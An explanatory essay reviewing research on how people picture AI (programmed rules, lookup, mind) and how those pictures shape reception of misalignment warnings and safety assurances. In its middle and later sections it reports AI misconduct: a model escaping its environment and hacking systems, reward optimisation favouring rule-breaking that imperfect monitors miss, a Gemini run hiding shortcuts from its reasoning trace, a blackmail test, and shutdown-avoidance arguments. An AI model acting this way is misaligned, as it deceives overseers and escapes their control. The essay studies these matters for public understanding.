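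Some people hold two theories of the same system at once. For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues interviewed 30 heavy Spotify users in Costa Rica and ran focus groups with 22 more, whom they asked to draw how the service worked. In one theory, Spotify is a social being that watches what you play to recommend things, and people drew it with eyes, arms or a smile. In the other, it is a machine that you train by telling it what you like. Some participants held both theories, and the researchers concluded that people can move between them. One student who said she didn't want to "humanize" Spotify still described it as a kind of person, a hacker.

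The theory someone voices can depend on who is listening. Several participants justified their theories by citing their profession. When someone described Spotify as a social being, an engineering student asked whether she was an arts major. Similarly, a programmer might call a chatbot "just statistics" among colleagues and talk about it differently at home.

The number of theories also depends on how researchers group people's answers. *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories* reports seven theories among Spotify users, while Siles and colleagues reported two. One study of Facebook's feed reports ten theories and another reports six beliefs, while French and Hancock reported four for Facebook and Twitter together. The studies' participants and methods differed too. The four views of AI are a grouping of the same kind, and a different grouping would give different percentages.

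A theory can also belong to a community more than to its individual members. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years with 43 organisers from 12 Chinese pop fan clubs. The organisers work out how a platform ranks posts and write tutorials, and ordinary fans then like, share and comment as instructed to make their idol more visible. The organisers estimate that about 10% of a club's followers join in on a normal day. In December 2020 the social media platform Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list because fan communities like these had repeatedly manipulated the main one.

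Ordinary fans don't help write the tutorials, so their behaviour shows what the club believes, but not necessarily what each fan believes. Reasoned argument wasn't enough to get them to act, and organisers also had to motivate them. People may likewise accept or reject warnings about AI because their community does, whatever they would say about how AI works. This is an inference, since the fans were judging how to promote a singer, not whether a system was safe.

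### What happens when people see the workings

If people hold a settled belief, they should show some resistance to new information that conflicts with it. Springer and Whittaker tested this with the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and updated the rating as the person typed. One version showed only a dial, while the other also coloured the words so users could see which ones had moved it.

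The researchers first had 12 students think aloud while they wrote about an emotional experience. With only the dial, half of the students formed an accurate idea of how it worked. One wondered whether it responded to the tone of her voice, although she was typing. The colours reassured some of them. One student had called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy. When she saw that it worked word by word, she excused it for finding something positive in a friend's arrest, because she had written "my best friend". Another had already decided that the meter compared the numbers of positive and negative words, but said "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart" when the colours didn't fit.

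A second study randomly gave 41 people one version or the other. Springer and Whittaker measured "expectation violation", the difference between each person's rating of their own text and the rating they thought the meter had given it. With only the dial, the larger this difference was, the less accurate people found the meter (a correlation of −0.90). With the coloured words, there was no clear relationship (−0.18).

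The effect of the colours depended on how closely the meter's rating matched the user's own. According to the study's statistical model, a user who fully agreed with the meter would rate its accuracy at about 7.0 with the dial alone and 5.6 with the colours. For a user whose rating was two points from the meter's, the colours would raise the accuracy score from about 3.5 to 4.2. The evidence is direct, because the same people used the system and judged it. But the study randomised only which version people used, not how much they disagreed with the meter, and 41 people are too few for precise figures.

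Users were partly right to lose confidence. The E-meter was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and it counted "thrilled" as positive when someone wrote "I was not thrilled". Users who agreed with its overall rating had no reason to suspect such mistakes until they saw the colours. Similarly, an honest explanation of what goes on inside an AI model might reassure a worried reader and worry a confident one.

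People also misjudge how an explanation will affect them. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 100 people tried two versions of a system, one of which used coloured words to explain its output. They expected that version to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. A poll on whether people would trust AI more if companies explained it measures only their expectations.

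### Predicting an algorithm

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, published in January 2026, tested people's theories as well as asking about them. Each of its 1,250 American participants saw political posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked very high or very low, but wasn't told the algorithm's rule. They practised on pairs of posts, learning each time whether they were right, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

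The researchers expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. It had to be available, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind, as likes do but commas don't. It had to be compact, meaning that people could grasp it as a single idea. And it had to be aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way (this sense is unrelated to AI alignment). An algorithm that ranks posts by likes but adds random errors fails the last condition.

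Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't. Even the hardest algorithm that met them (79.6%) was much easier to predict than the easiest one that didn't (61.6%). Technical complexity mattered little. People could predict a ranking by writing quality, as judged by a large language model, but not one that simply counted words like "I" and "me".

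Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave a description that matched it well, and 85 said they had no idea. The other thousand or so offered a theory that was mostly or entirely wrong. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and views, 44% thought it used them. More than 50 people said they added factors to their first theory when practice contradicted it. The revised theories were often too vague to disprove, such as "something to do with" views, dates and Trump. These answers are the best evidence that people will produce a theory when asked, although many admitted they were unsure.

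About 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One woman put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, though her algorithm compared likes, retweets and views, not length. In her set of posts, length happened to correlate with those counts.

A person can likewise predict a chatbot well by thinking of it as a helpful assistant, because that idea comes to mind easily, is simple, and usually matches what the chatbot does. But the study tested ordinary behaviour, and according to its discussion, anticipating errors often requires knowing how the system works inside. Many warnings about misaligned AI concern unusual situations, such as when a system could gain something by deceiving its testers. Predicting a chatbot well in everyday use gives people little basis for judging those warnings.

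### From a view to the acceptance of a claim

Suppose a survey reports that people with the mind view are more likely to accept warnings about AI. If many of them made up their answers on the spot, the survey will probably understate any real link. Statisticians can estimate by how much. They call the share of variation in a set of answers that reflects lasting differences between people its reliability, and if the errors are random,

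observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

If the true correlation between people's pictures of AI and their responses to the warning is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.5 for the question about AI and 0.8 for the question about the warning, the survey would find a correlation of only about 0.32. A weak result therefore doesn't prove that people's pictures of AI are unimportant. Pollsters don't seem to have published reliability figures for these beliefs. Producing them would require asking the same people twice.

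Surveys can also create a link between how people picture AI and which claims they accept if people describe AI first, as in the metaphor study, and that answer affects their later ones. An experiment can avoid this by randomly assigning people one picture of AI or another before they read the warning. This shows how a picture can affect their response, but they may not keep a picture they have only just been given.

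Researchers would get stronger evidence by asking people how they picture AI weeks before showing them the claim. They would ask in more than one way and include predictions, such as whether an AI could do something nobody had told it to do. Without that, "people with view X accept claim Y" describes a tendency among people who gave a certain answer on one day. We can't infer from it why any one of them accepted the claim, or whether they would still accept it if their picture of AI changed.

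## If people think AI follows written rules, what do they make of misalignment?

If programmers wrote every rule an AI follows, it is hard to see how the AI could turn against them. People with the programmed-rules view, perhaps a third of American adults, therefore have a respectable reason to dismiss warnings about misalignment. Their argument might go like this:

1. People write the program.
2. A program follows its instructions and does nothing else.
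3. So a harmful AI needs a programmer who meant harm or made a mistake.
4. So the remedy is a better rule or, failing that, the off switch.

This argument is a reconstruction. Researchers have collected written replies that contain one or two of its steps, but apparently nobody has asked the same people about all four. The argument works well for ordinary software. If a payroll program underpays the night shift, somebody either rigged it or made an error, and a programmer can find and correct the faulty line.

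### From the program to the programmer

People write much of an AI product, but not the model's weights, which determine most of its behaviour. A programmer could read every line of the training software without learning whether the finished model will flatter its users.

A language model obeys an instruction such as "stay inside the test environment" only as reliably as training has made it obey. Sceptics are therefore wrong to dismiss the warning about misalignment on the grounds that an AI does only what people have told it to do. In one sense a model does follow its instructions exactly, because the computer carries out each multiplication as specified. But no single multiplication is about flattery or hacking, so this precision doesn't guarantee how the model will behave.

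In the Hugging Face incident, which became widely known in summer 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its sealed-off environment and hacked other systems. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) explains how a model can appear to understand a safety instruction and still act against it. Suppose that during training a model earns points for finishing a task and loses points when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns 10 extra points and getting caught loses 50, breaking it raises the model's score on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns more points, so it can produce a model that treats the rule as an obstacle. This analysis of incentives doesn't prove that they caused the incident.

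Training can cause harm by rewarding something other than what the developers wanted, even without malice or a coding error. You could call this a mistake, since the developers chose the rewards, but it needn't involve a faulty line of code, and a better rule may not fix it.

### What a penalty does

A training run at Google is a good example of the difference between training a model and writing it a rule. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's reasoning trace. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing software that passes the tests but doesn't work.

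Google's safety report, quoted in Vincent Cheng's *Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, shows that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the penalty had worked like a written rule against shortcuts, shortcuts should have become rarer.

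A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts, or by taking them and not writing about them. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because training can teach a model to take more of them anyway. The run with the penalty was also small, and Google didn't use it for any product.

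Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers read reasoning traces to look for misbehaviour, but the traces were already an imperfect guide, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) suggests. Developers can partly control a model by changing its training and testing the result, but they can't assume it has learned the rule they had in mind.

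Cutting the power stops an AI whether it was trained or programmed, provided that people notice the problem in time, know where the AI is running and are willing to lose the service. Russell warns about a machine that has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. This sounds absurd to people who think AI follows written rules, because no sensible programmer would write an instruction to resist shutdown.

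The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This doesn't show that they think a switch would be enough. Some may want a guarantee because they doubt the switch would work.

### How many people give this reason?

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the replies of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a reply could count under more than one.

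| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | 17 |

The idea that AI follows written rules comes up in arguments that people can control it. One person wrote, "It will only do as programed." Another thought that AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways". A third admitted to not fully understanding AI, but didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer it was running on.

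These replies are direct evidence of the link, because each person gives their description of AI as a reason to reject a claim about its danger. But they may have thought of the reason after making up their minds. Rethink Priorities also warns that someone who gave up one objection might still disagree because of another.

Only thirty people, less than 3% of those surveyed, gave this reason, and some of them were counting on regulation, not programming. If a third of the sample pictured written rules, as in Searchlight's survey two years later, then about 370 people held the view and at most 30 used it to reject the statement. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and people don't list every reason they have. Still, it suggests that far fewer people think of the argument than hold the belief behind it. The researchers didn't code the replies of people who agreed with the statement,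 so we don't know how many of them also thought that programmers write the rules.

Correcting the belief that AI follows written rules might not change much. One person who dismissed the danger as something from films wrote that AIs "work off programs", then conceded that they also learn all the time, but still couldn't see one learning to take over humanity. Other objections are out of date. One respondent, who thought AI wasn't yet a threat, pointed out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. That person might answer differently after the Hugging Face incident.

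Someone who thinks only people can make AI harmful may also worry about what people will do with it. One respondent thought governments using AI against their own citizens were a much greater danger than a rogue AI. That fear is reasonable and doesn't depend on a mistake about how AI works.

### "We told it not to"

The belief that AI follows programmed rules makes warnings about misalignment sound far-fetched, and it can also lead people to accept weak assurances. Suppose a company announces that it has instructed its model never to deceive anyone. The model may not follow that instruction, so the company would have to test whether it does, including in situations where deceiving someone would help it finish its task. But someone with the programmed-rules view may think the announcement settles the matter, as it more or less would if a bank had programmed its cash machines never to pay out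 more than the customer's balance.

One of Rethink Priorities' respondents came close to this inference unprompted, arguing that companies can clearly control exactly what AI does because most AI projects have managed to filter out illegal or sexual content. But a filter shows only that a company can block some kinds of text, which is much less than controlling what a model does while it operates other software by itself.

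Asking a model about its rules reveals little about whether it will follow them. Baum points out that a model may show a good understanding of safety rules in conversation but fail to apply them when it is about to launch an attack. An audience could therefore be impressed when a chatbot correctly explains why hacking is wrong, yet learn little about the risk.

Nobody appears to have measured whether people who think AI follows programmed rules accept such assurances more readily than others do. They might even accept them less readily. If they believe the company wrote every rule, they would see every failure as the company's doing, and one scandal might be enough for them to stop believing anything it says about safety.

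The lookup view supports a similar argument. If an AI retrieves stored answers, then a bad answer comes from a bad record, and the remedy is to correct or delete that record. Warnings about an AI with its own goals sound odd on this view, because stored records don't have goals. One of the 342 respondents thought AI might become a concern in a few years but for now was "just taking information and rewriting it". To someone who thinks this way, a company's promise that it has removed all dangerous material from its data could sound decisive.

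Cleaning up the documents helps when a chatbot searches them for answers. But a model can also invent a falsehood that appears in no document, or combine harmless facts into harmful advice. No one could have removed the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's training run by deleting a record, because the model had learned them through scoring. We can again only infer how people with the lookup view respond to such a promise.

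### Experts who know that nobody writes the rules

Ignorance doesn't explain all of this, since people who know that developers train AI also disagree about whether it will stay under control. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, all of whom knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms. Of these, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that we can always turn our AIs off if they behave badly.

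Experts who held one of these beliefs tended to hold the other, and to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. Experts with the "uncontrollable agent" perspective think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Not every expert fits one of these perspectives. The average answer on whether future AIs will be tools without goals was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, near the middle.

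Field suspects that some of the sceptics are unfamiliar with research on AI safety. Among experts who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. This is a correlation, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety. The sample also included professional safety researchers, whose jobs could explain both their knowledge and their worry. Only about 10% of the experts Field emailed took part, so the percentages may not hold for experts as a whole.

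Field gave participants a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This suggests that ignorance of the arguments is not the main problem.

An expert can accept that a model's weights come from training and still argue that the model is a tool, because it acts only when someone runs it and its developers can test and retrain it. This is a better argument than "It will only do as programed", and explaining how models learn doesn't refute it.

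### "Grown, not crafted"

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue against the view that AI follows programmed rules. They write that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it" (quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*). They mean that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can produce a capable model without anyone understanding what happens inside it. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, grants that AIs are code running on computers but contrasts them with traditional handcrafted software.

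Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't make an AI do what they want just by training it to be nice. They compare training to evolution, which gave peacocks long tails that make it harder to escape predators. Nobody could have predicted those tails from the general principle of natural selection.

Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why it matters how people picture AI. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself MechaHitler. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, another page of the supplement, they argue that this would be bad in one way if Grok's builders had intended it, and bad in a different way if the builders had been aiming at something else and couldn't predict the result. They concede in a footnote that both intent and a failure to foresee the result can contribute to a mishap. Someone who thinks AI follows programmed rules could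 therefore be right to ask what xAI had told Grok to do, but should also ask whether xAI had failed to predict how Grok would behave.

"Grown" is a fair description of how models come about, but it doesn't imply that nobody can control them. Farmers reliably grow wheat without understanding all of its genes. They have thousands of years of experience with the crop, though, and nobody has ever grown an AI more capable than people. The metaphor leaves open how much testing and retraining could make up for that inexperience.

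Critics disagree about whether engineers grow AIs. Mind Matters (2025) questions the idea, and expects people to worry less once they understand that text generators cannot think. Understanding AI's review accepts it, and accepts that developers can't reliably give AIs human values. But it argues that living things, wars and elections are complex too, so a superintelligent AI would also struggle to predict and control them, and would have to learn from slow experiments as people do. It adds that people can change how today's models behave by prompting or further training, and could probably use other AIs to defend themselves against a rogue one.

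In *More Was Possible*, Collier can't guess whether the book will convince the newcomers it is written for. Nobody seems to have tested the "grown" message by itself on the public. The closest attempt is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about the book. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

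The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The survey didn't ask how people thought AI worked, so it can't show whether anyone stopped believing that AI follows programmed rules, or whether that change made them more worried.

A short description can change how some people say they understand AI. In a pilot for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people first defined AI in their own words, and one of four common themes was that humans program and design it. They then read a one-line definition of AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and 21% said their understanding had changed. But the institute's larger experiments were about bias in AI, not misalignment.

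People may not need a new theory of AI to take a warning seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August 2026. Warnings from technology executives had not convinced conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible, but in a later round an account of the Hugging Face incident had a sizable effect. The firm had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. In the first round, participants supported a set of safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The firm's list included a "kill switch", which someone who thinks AI only follows written rules could support just as easily.

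## Does seeing AI as having intentions change how safety claims are received?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers have changed how much of a mind people see in AI and how far people trust safety testing, but apparently never both in the same study. The survey results are also hard to reconcile. Americans find AI more threatening when it is described as sentient, yet those who see more of a mind in language models tend to see less risk.

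The question of who wrote the harmful instruction stops people with the programmed-rules view, but people with the mind view don't need to ask it, because anything with intentions can have bad ones. Russell's warning about the off switch should therefore sound natural to people with the mind view.

Seeing AI as having a mind could also make a company's assurances more comforting. If a company says its model is honest and cares about its users, this means little to someone with the lookup view, because a database can't care. Someone with the mind view may take it as evidence of good character and relax, as they would about a babysitter the neighbours recommend. A babysitter's record with one family is decent evidence of how they will behave with the next, but it is less clear that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. In Google's training run, the model wrote less about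 shortcuts but did not take fewer of them. A careful listener would want to know how the company tested the model's honesty in situations where lying would have helped the model.

Other people don't think AI has a mind, and they find that reassuring. They may say that an AI that feels nothing has no reason to harm anyone.

### No feelings, no danger?

People hurt one another out of anger, greed, jealousy or fear. If a chatbot feels none of these, it seems to have no motive to harm anyone, and the idea of an AI takeover seems like fiction.

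The argument wrongly assumes that a motive has to be a feeling. A chess program feels nothing, but that makes no difference to the person losing to it. The program compares the positions that each move could lead to, picks a move that improves its chances, and finds another line of attack if you block the first.

Russell's argument depends only on this kind of goal. An AI agent that chooses actions by how likely they are to finish a long job will tend to choose ones that delay its own shutdown, unless its training counteracts this. It doesn't have to fear death or resent the person who can shut it down. Pity and guilt also keep people from doing a good deal of harm, and a system that feels nothing would lack those restraints.

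Still, the argument is partly right. If AI has no feelings, it won't seek revenge or enjoy cruelty, and people are right to ignore stories that depend on either. In animals, wanting is closely tied to feeling, as hunger is to the search for food. We know of no living thing that pursues ambitious goals for years and feels nothing, so it isn't silly to doubt that a machine could. And the chess program pursues its goal only on the board and does nothing to stop you from unplugging the computer.

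The doubt is then about whether AI systems have goals broad and lasting enough to be dangerous, which researchers can investigate by watching what the systems do. The OpenAI model in the Hugging Face incident acted outside the bounds of its task. That doesn't prove it had a lasting goal, but people could worry about its behavior without first settling whether it had feelings.

Many people outside the field can apparently imagine a language model that seeks power but has no feelings. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a survey that asked 1,099 American adults how far language models had each of 14 capacities. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that people tend to answer alike, put seeking power, having motivations of one's own and deciding one's own goals in one group, and having feelings and experiencing emotions in another. On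 a scale up to 100, people gave language models an average of 44.1 for seeking power and 31.9 for having feelings, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which draws on the same series of surveys.

In a later study by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, intentions, beliefs and free will fell into the same group as the emotional capacities, so people who denied that a model had emotions also tended to deny that it had intentions. The studies' different lists of capacities may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' list had 40 items, including bodily ones such as getting tired, and intentions and emotions may seem similar by comparison. Neither result shows that anyone concludes AI is harmless because it lacks feelings. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people why they aren't worried.

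### Two kinds of mind

The fullest data on seeing AI as having a mind and fearing it come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, began in 2021. Questions in the main survey refer to "sentient" AI, and in a 2023 supplement the researchers repeated some of them without that word. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports that people see AI as more threatening when the question describes it as sentient, but it gives this result in a single sentence, without figures.

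This fits Dreksler's finding that most of the public thinks AI with experiences would be more dangerous than AI without them. The AIMS result seems to come from comparing two surveys of different people, which is weaker evidence than randomly assigning the wording within one survey. It also concerns a machine described as sentient, and a person can fear such a machine while still thinking of ChatGPT as a database.

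Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* suggests that sentient AI threatens people's sense that humans are special, or makes them fear losing control. In 2023, 70% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, but 71% also supported one on AI-enhanced humans and 72% one on robot-human hybrids. People already accept that an enhanced human has a mind, so the near-identical support for all three bans may reflect a general unease about radical technology more than a fear of AI having a mind.

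Comparisons between individuals in the 2023 supplement showed the opposite relationship. People who attributed more mind to language models perceived less risk from AI, found it less threatening and trusted it more. This is a correlation, but we would expect the reverse if seeing AI as having a mind made takeover arguments easier to believe.

How the researchers measured mind partly explains this result. Pauketat and colleagues averaged 14 capacities into one score, including "upholding human values", "maintaining human-safe goals" and "being friendly with humans". Someone who thinks a model has safe goals will see less danger in it. Only three of the items were about a model wanting power or having its own goals and motivations. Correlating those three with perceived risk would test the takeover prediction much better, but the published correlations use the combined score.

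Responses to the 14 items also suggest that people who see a mind in AI picture different kinds of mind. Those who rated language models as rational also tended to rate them as friendly and safe, while ratings for seeking power varied separately. I expect someone who pictures a sensible helper to welcome an assurance about a model's character, and someone who pictures an agent with its own plans to take a takeover warning seriously.

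That would also explain the conflicting surveys. The word "sentient" may make people think of the creature with plans, while those who have just chatted with a polite assistant may think of the helper. This is only an inference, but Rapp's novices did switch from one picture to the other within a conversation.

Trends over time don't establish whether seeing AI as having intentions changes how people receive safety claims. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that Americans came to see both more mind and more threat in AI between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out during that period, along with a lot of news about its abilities and the dangers of AI. Both averages could have risen because some people came to see more mind in AI while others came to see more threat.

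### Machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues tested for a causal effect by randomly assigning 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about what language models are, or no video. They recruited the participants in November 2024, and none had special knowledge of AI or computer science. The videos were all under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how models learn from data.

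The videos differed in one part, which followed Dennett's three stances. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions, with agency and intentions. All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

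The average rating across the 40 capacities was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The video had mentioned five of the capacities, but the difference remained without those five, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard. Ratings were higher after the companion video for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47), and for the emotional group, which included intentions (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities hardly differed.

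The companion video made people slightly more willing to credit a model with intentions, but an average of 2.15 is still close to the bottom of the scale, so few can have been convinced that it had any. People who watched the machine or tool video attributed about as much of a mind to AI as people who watched no video. A short mechanical explanation may therefore do little to correct someone who sees too much of a mind in a chatbot.

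Participants who watched the tool video also reported more trust in what language models produce (4.77) than those who watched the companion video (4.31). The other two groups fell in between, so the tool video could have raised trust, the companion video could have lowered it, or both. None of these explanations supports the idea that seeing AI as having a mind makes people trust it more. The metaphor study found a small link between human-like comparisons and trust, but it was only a correlation.

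Most alignment claims also depend on a different kind of trust than trust in outputs. A person may doubt an AI companion's facts and still believe that it means well. The experiment didn't measure whether viewers thought a model would deceive its developers, or whether they would believe a company that said the model wouldn't.

In August 2025 the researchers showed the same videos to another 604 people. The companion video raised the ratings again, but by no more than before. Over nine months, ratings for emotional capacities had barely changed, and ratings for cognitive capacities had fallen. So there was no sign that people saw more intention in chatbots as chatbots became more familiar.

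This time the participants also answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, an invented language model called Theta gave an answer and an explanation. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted its answer. One response stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

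People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. They accepted about 80% of the wrong answers, a high rate of false trust. The videos made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. Agreement fell from 85% for consistent explanations to 62% for contradictory ones across all groups, and from 87% to 57% among people who had watched the machine video.

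A reader who pictures AI as a machine may be quicker to notice when an explanation contradicts itself, or less inclined to forgive it. That is a reasonable response to a bad argument, but half of the self-contradictory explanations came with the right answer, so rejecting them all would have been right no more often than accepting them all. If readers treated safety reports the same way, they would be more likely to catch a report that contradicted itself, but not one that was consistent and wrong.

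### Changing only the words

Press releases and news stories often say that a model thinks, decides or wants. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this wording affects readers' opinions.

Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans without a computer science background each read seven or eight pages of published articles. Most read about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things like films and products. The researchers had edited these texts into a human-like version and a neutral one. The human-like version says that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers also changed who was acting, so "AI is crafting content" might become "AI is being used to produce content".

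The other 97 people read a text about the dangers of AI. It combined an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

Before and after reading, everyone answered questions that the researchers turned into 13 measures. These covered who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

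*BF*₁₀ = *P*(data | there is an effect) / *P*(data | there is no effect).

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data were ten times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none, and a factor of 1/10 means the reverse. The study treated anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but this method can also give evidence that there is none.

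When the researchers combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The data were about eight times as probable if the wording had no effect on confidence in safety testing as if it had one, and about seven times as probable in the case of fear of losing control. These results depend on how large an effect the researchers were looking for, which was typically about half a point on these five-point scales. The differences were around 0.03 of a point, so any immediate effect of the wording is probably small.

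| What people read | Confidence in safety testing, before and after | Fear of losing control, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 2.14 → 2.32 | 3.17 → 2.88 |
| Language models, neutral wording | 2.07 → 2.34 | 3.23 → 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 2.22 → 2.38 | 3.19 → 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | 2.33 → 2.46 | 3.18 → 2.49 |
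| Dangers of AI | 2.17 → 1.85 | 3.21 → 3.07 |

The text about dangers did lower readers' confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor was 36.87, which means that someone who started out thinking a change was as likely as not should end up about 97% sure there was one. The evidence that readers came to see AI as worse for society was stronger, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000.

The questions about testing differed before and after, which alone could have moved the scores. But the other four groups answered the same two sets of questions and became slightly more confident. The danger text lowered confidence by about half a point relative to those groups.

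The later questions asked how far testing can prevent harmful use, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Some doubt is healthy, because tests can find such problems but don't remove them. However, Anthropic's blackmail result came from a safety test, so readers who lost confidence could just as well have concluded that testing works because it revealed the model's behavior.

Scores for fear of losing control fell in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe, because the questions had again changed. The first set asked about milder things, such as whether people might rely too much on AI, while the second asked whether they might be unable to turn it off, so fewer people agreed. Scores fell least in the danger group, which suggests that the text kept fear higher than it would otherwise have been. However, the study tested only the change within that group, and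 the result was inconclusive.

The topic of the text also seems to have mattered more than its wording. Fear of losing control fell about half as much among people who read about language models as among those who read about recommendation systems. Readers of both versions of the language-model text had just read that nobody fully understands these models, and one of the later questions was whether AI might act in ways that nobody fully understands.

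### Why a video worked and a verb didn't

The two experiments tested different things, so their results don't conflict, even though only one seems to show that human-like descriptions matter. Chen and colleagues changed the message by telling some people that a language model could be a companion, while Hou and colleagues kept the message and changed only the words. Reading that a model "answers" instead of "outputs an answer" tells people nothing new about it. People use such verbs for machines all the time, as Kempton's informants did for thermostats.

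The experiments also measured different things. The videos changed what people thought a model could do, but those people weren't asked about safety. Readers of the edited articles were asked about safety, but not about whether a model has intentions. The closest measure of that was a writing task in which participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Those who had read the human-like text about language models were no more likely to describe the chatbot in human terms than those who had read the neutral text.

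The wording probably didn't change how people pictured AI. If so, we would expect their opinions about safety to stay the same, whether or not those opinions depend on the mind view. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about the mind view, though it is good evidence about the effect of verbs. A better test would show people the companion video and then ask them to judge a takeover argument or a company's assurance.

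The danger text doesn't settle the question either, because the researchers left its language unedited and it described a model that made threats. We can't tell how much of its effect came from the facts and how much from the picture of a scheming machine. Its readers used more human-like language in their own writing afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

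Both teams recruited participants on Prolific. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* found that Prolific users perceive less risk from AI than a sample from the polling company Ipsos, even after adjusting for demographics. This doesn't undermine the comparisons between randomly assigned groups, but a more worried public might respond differently to the same video or article.

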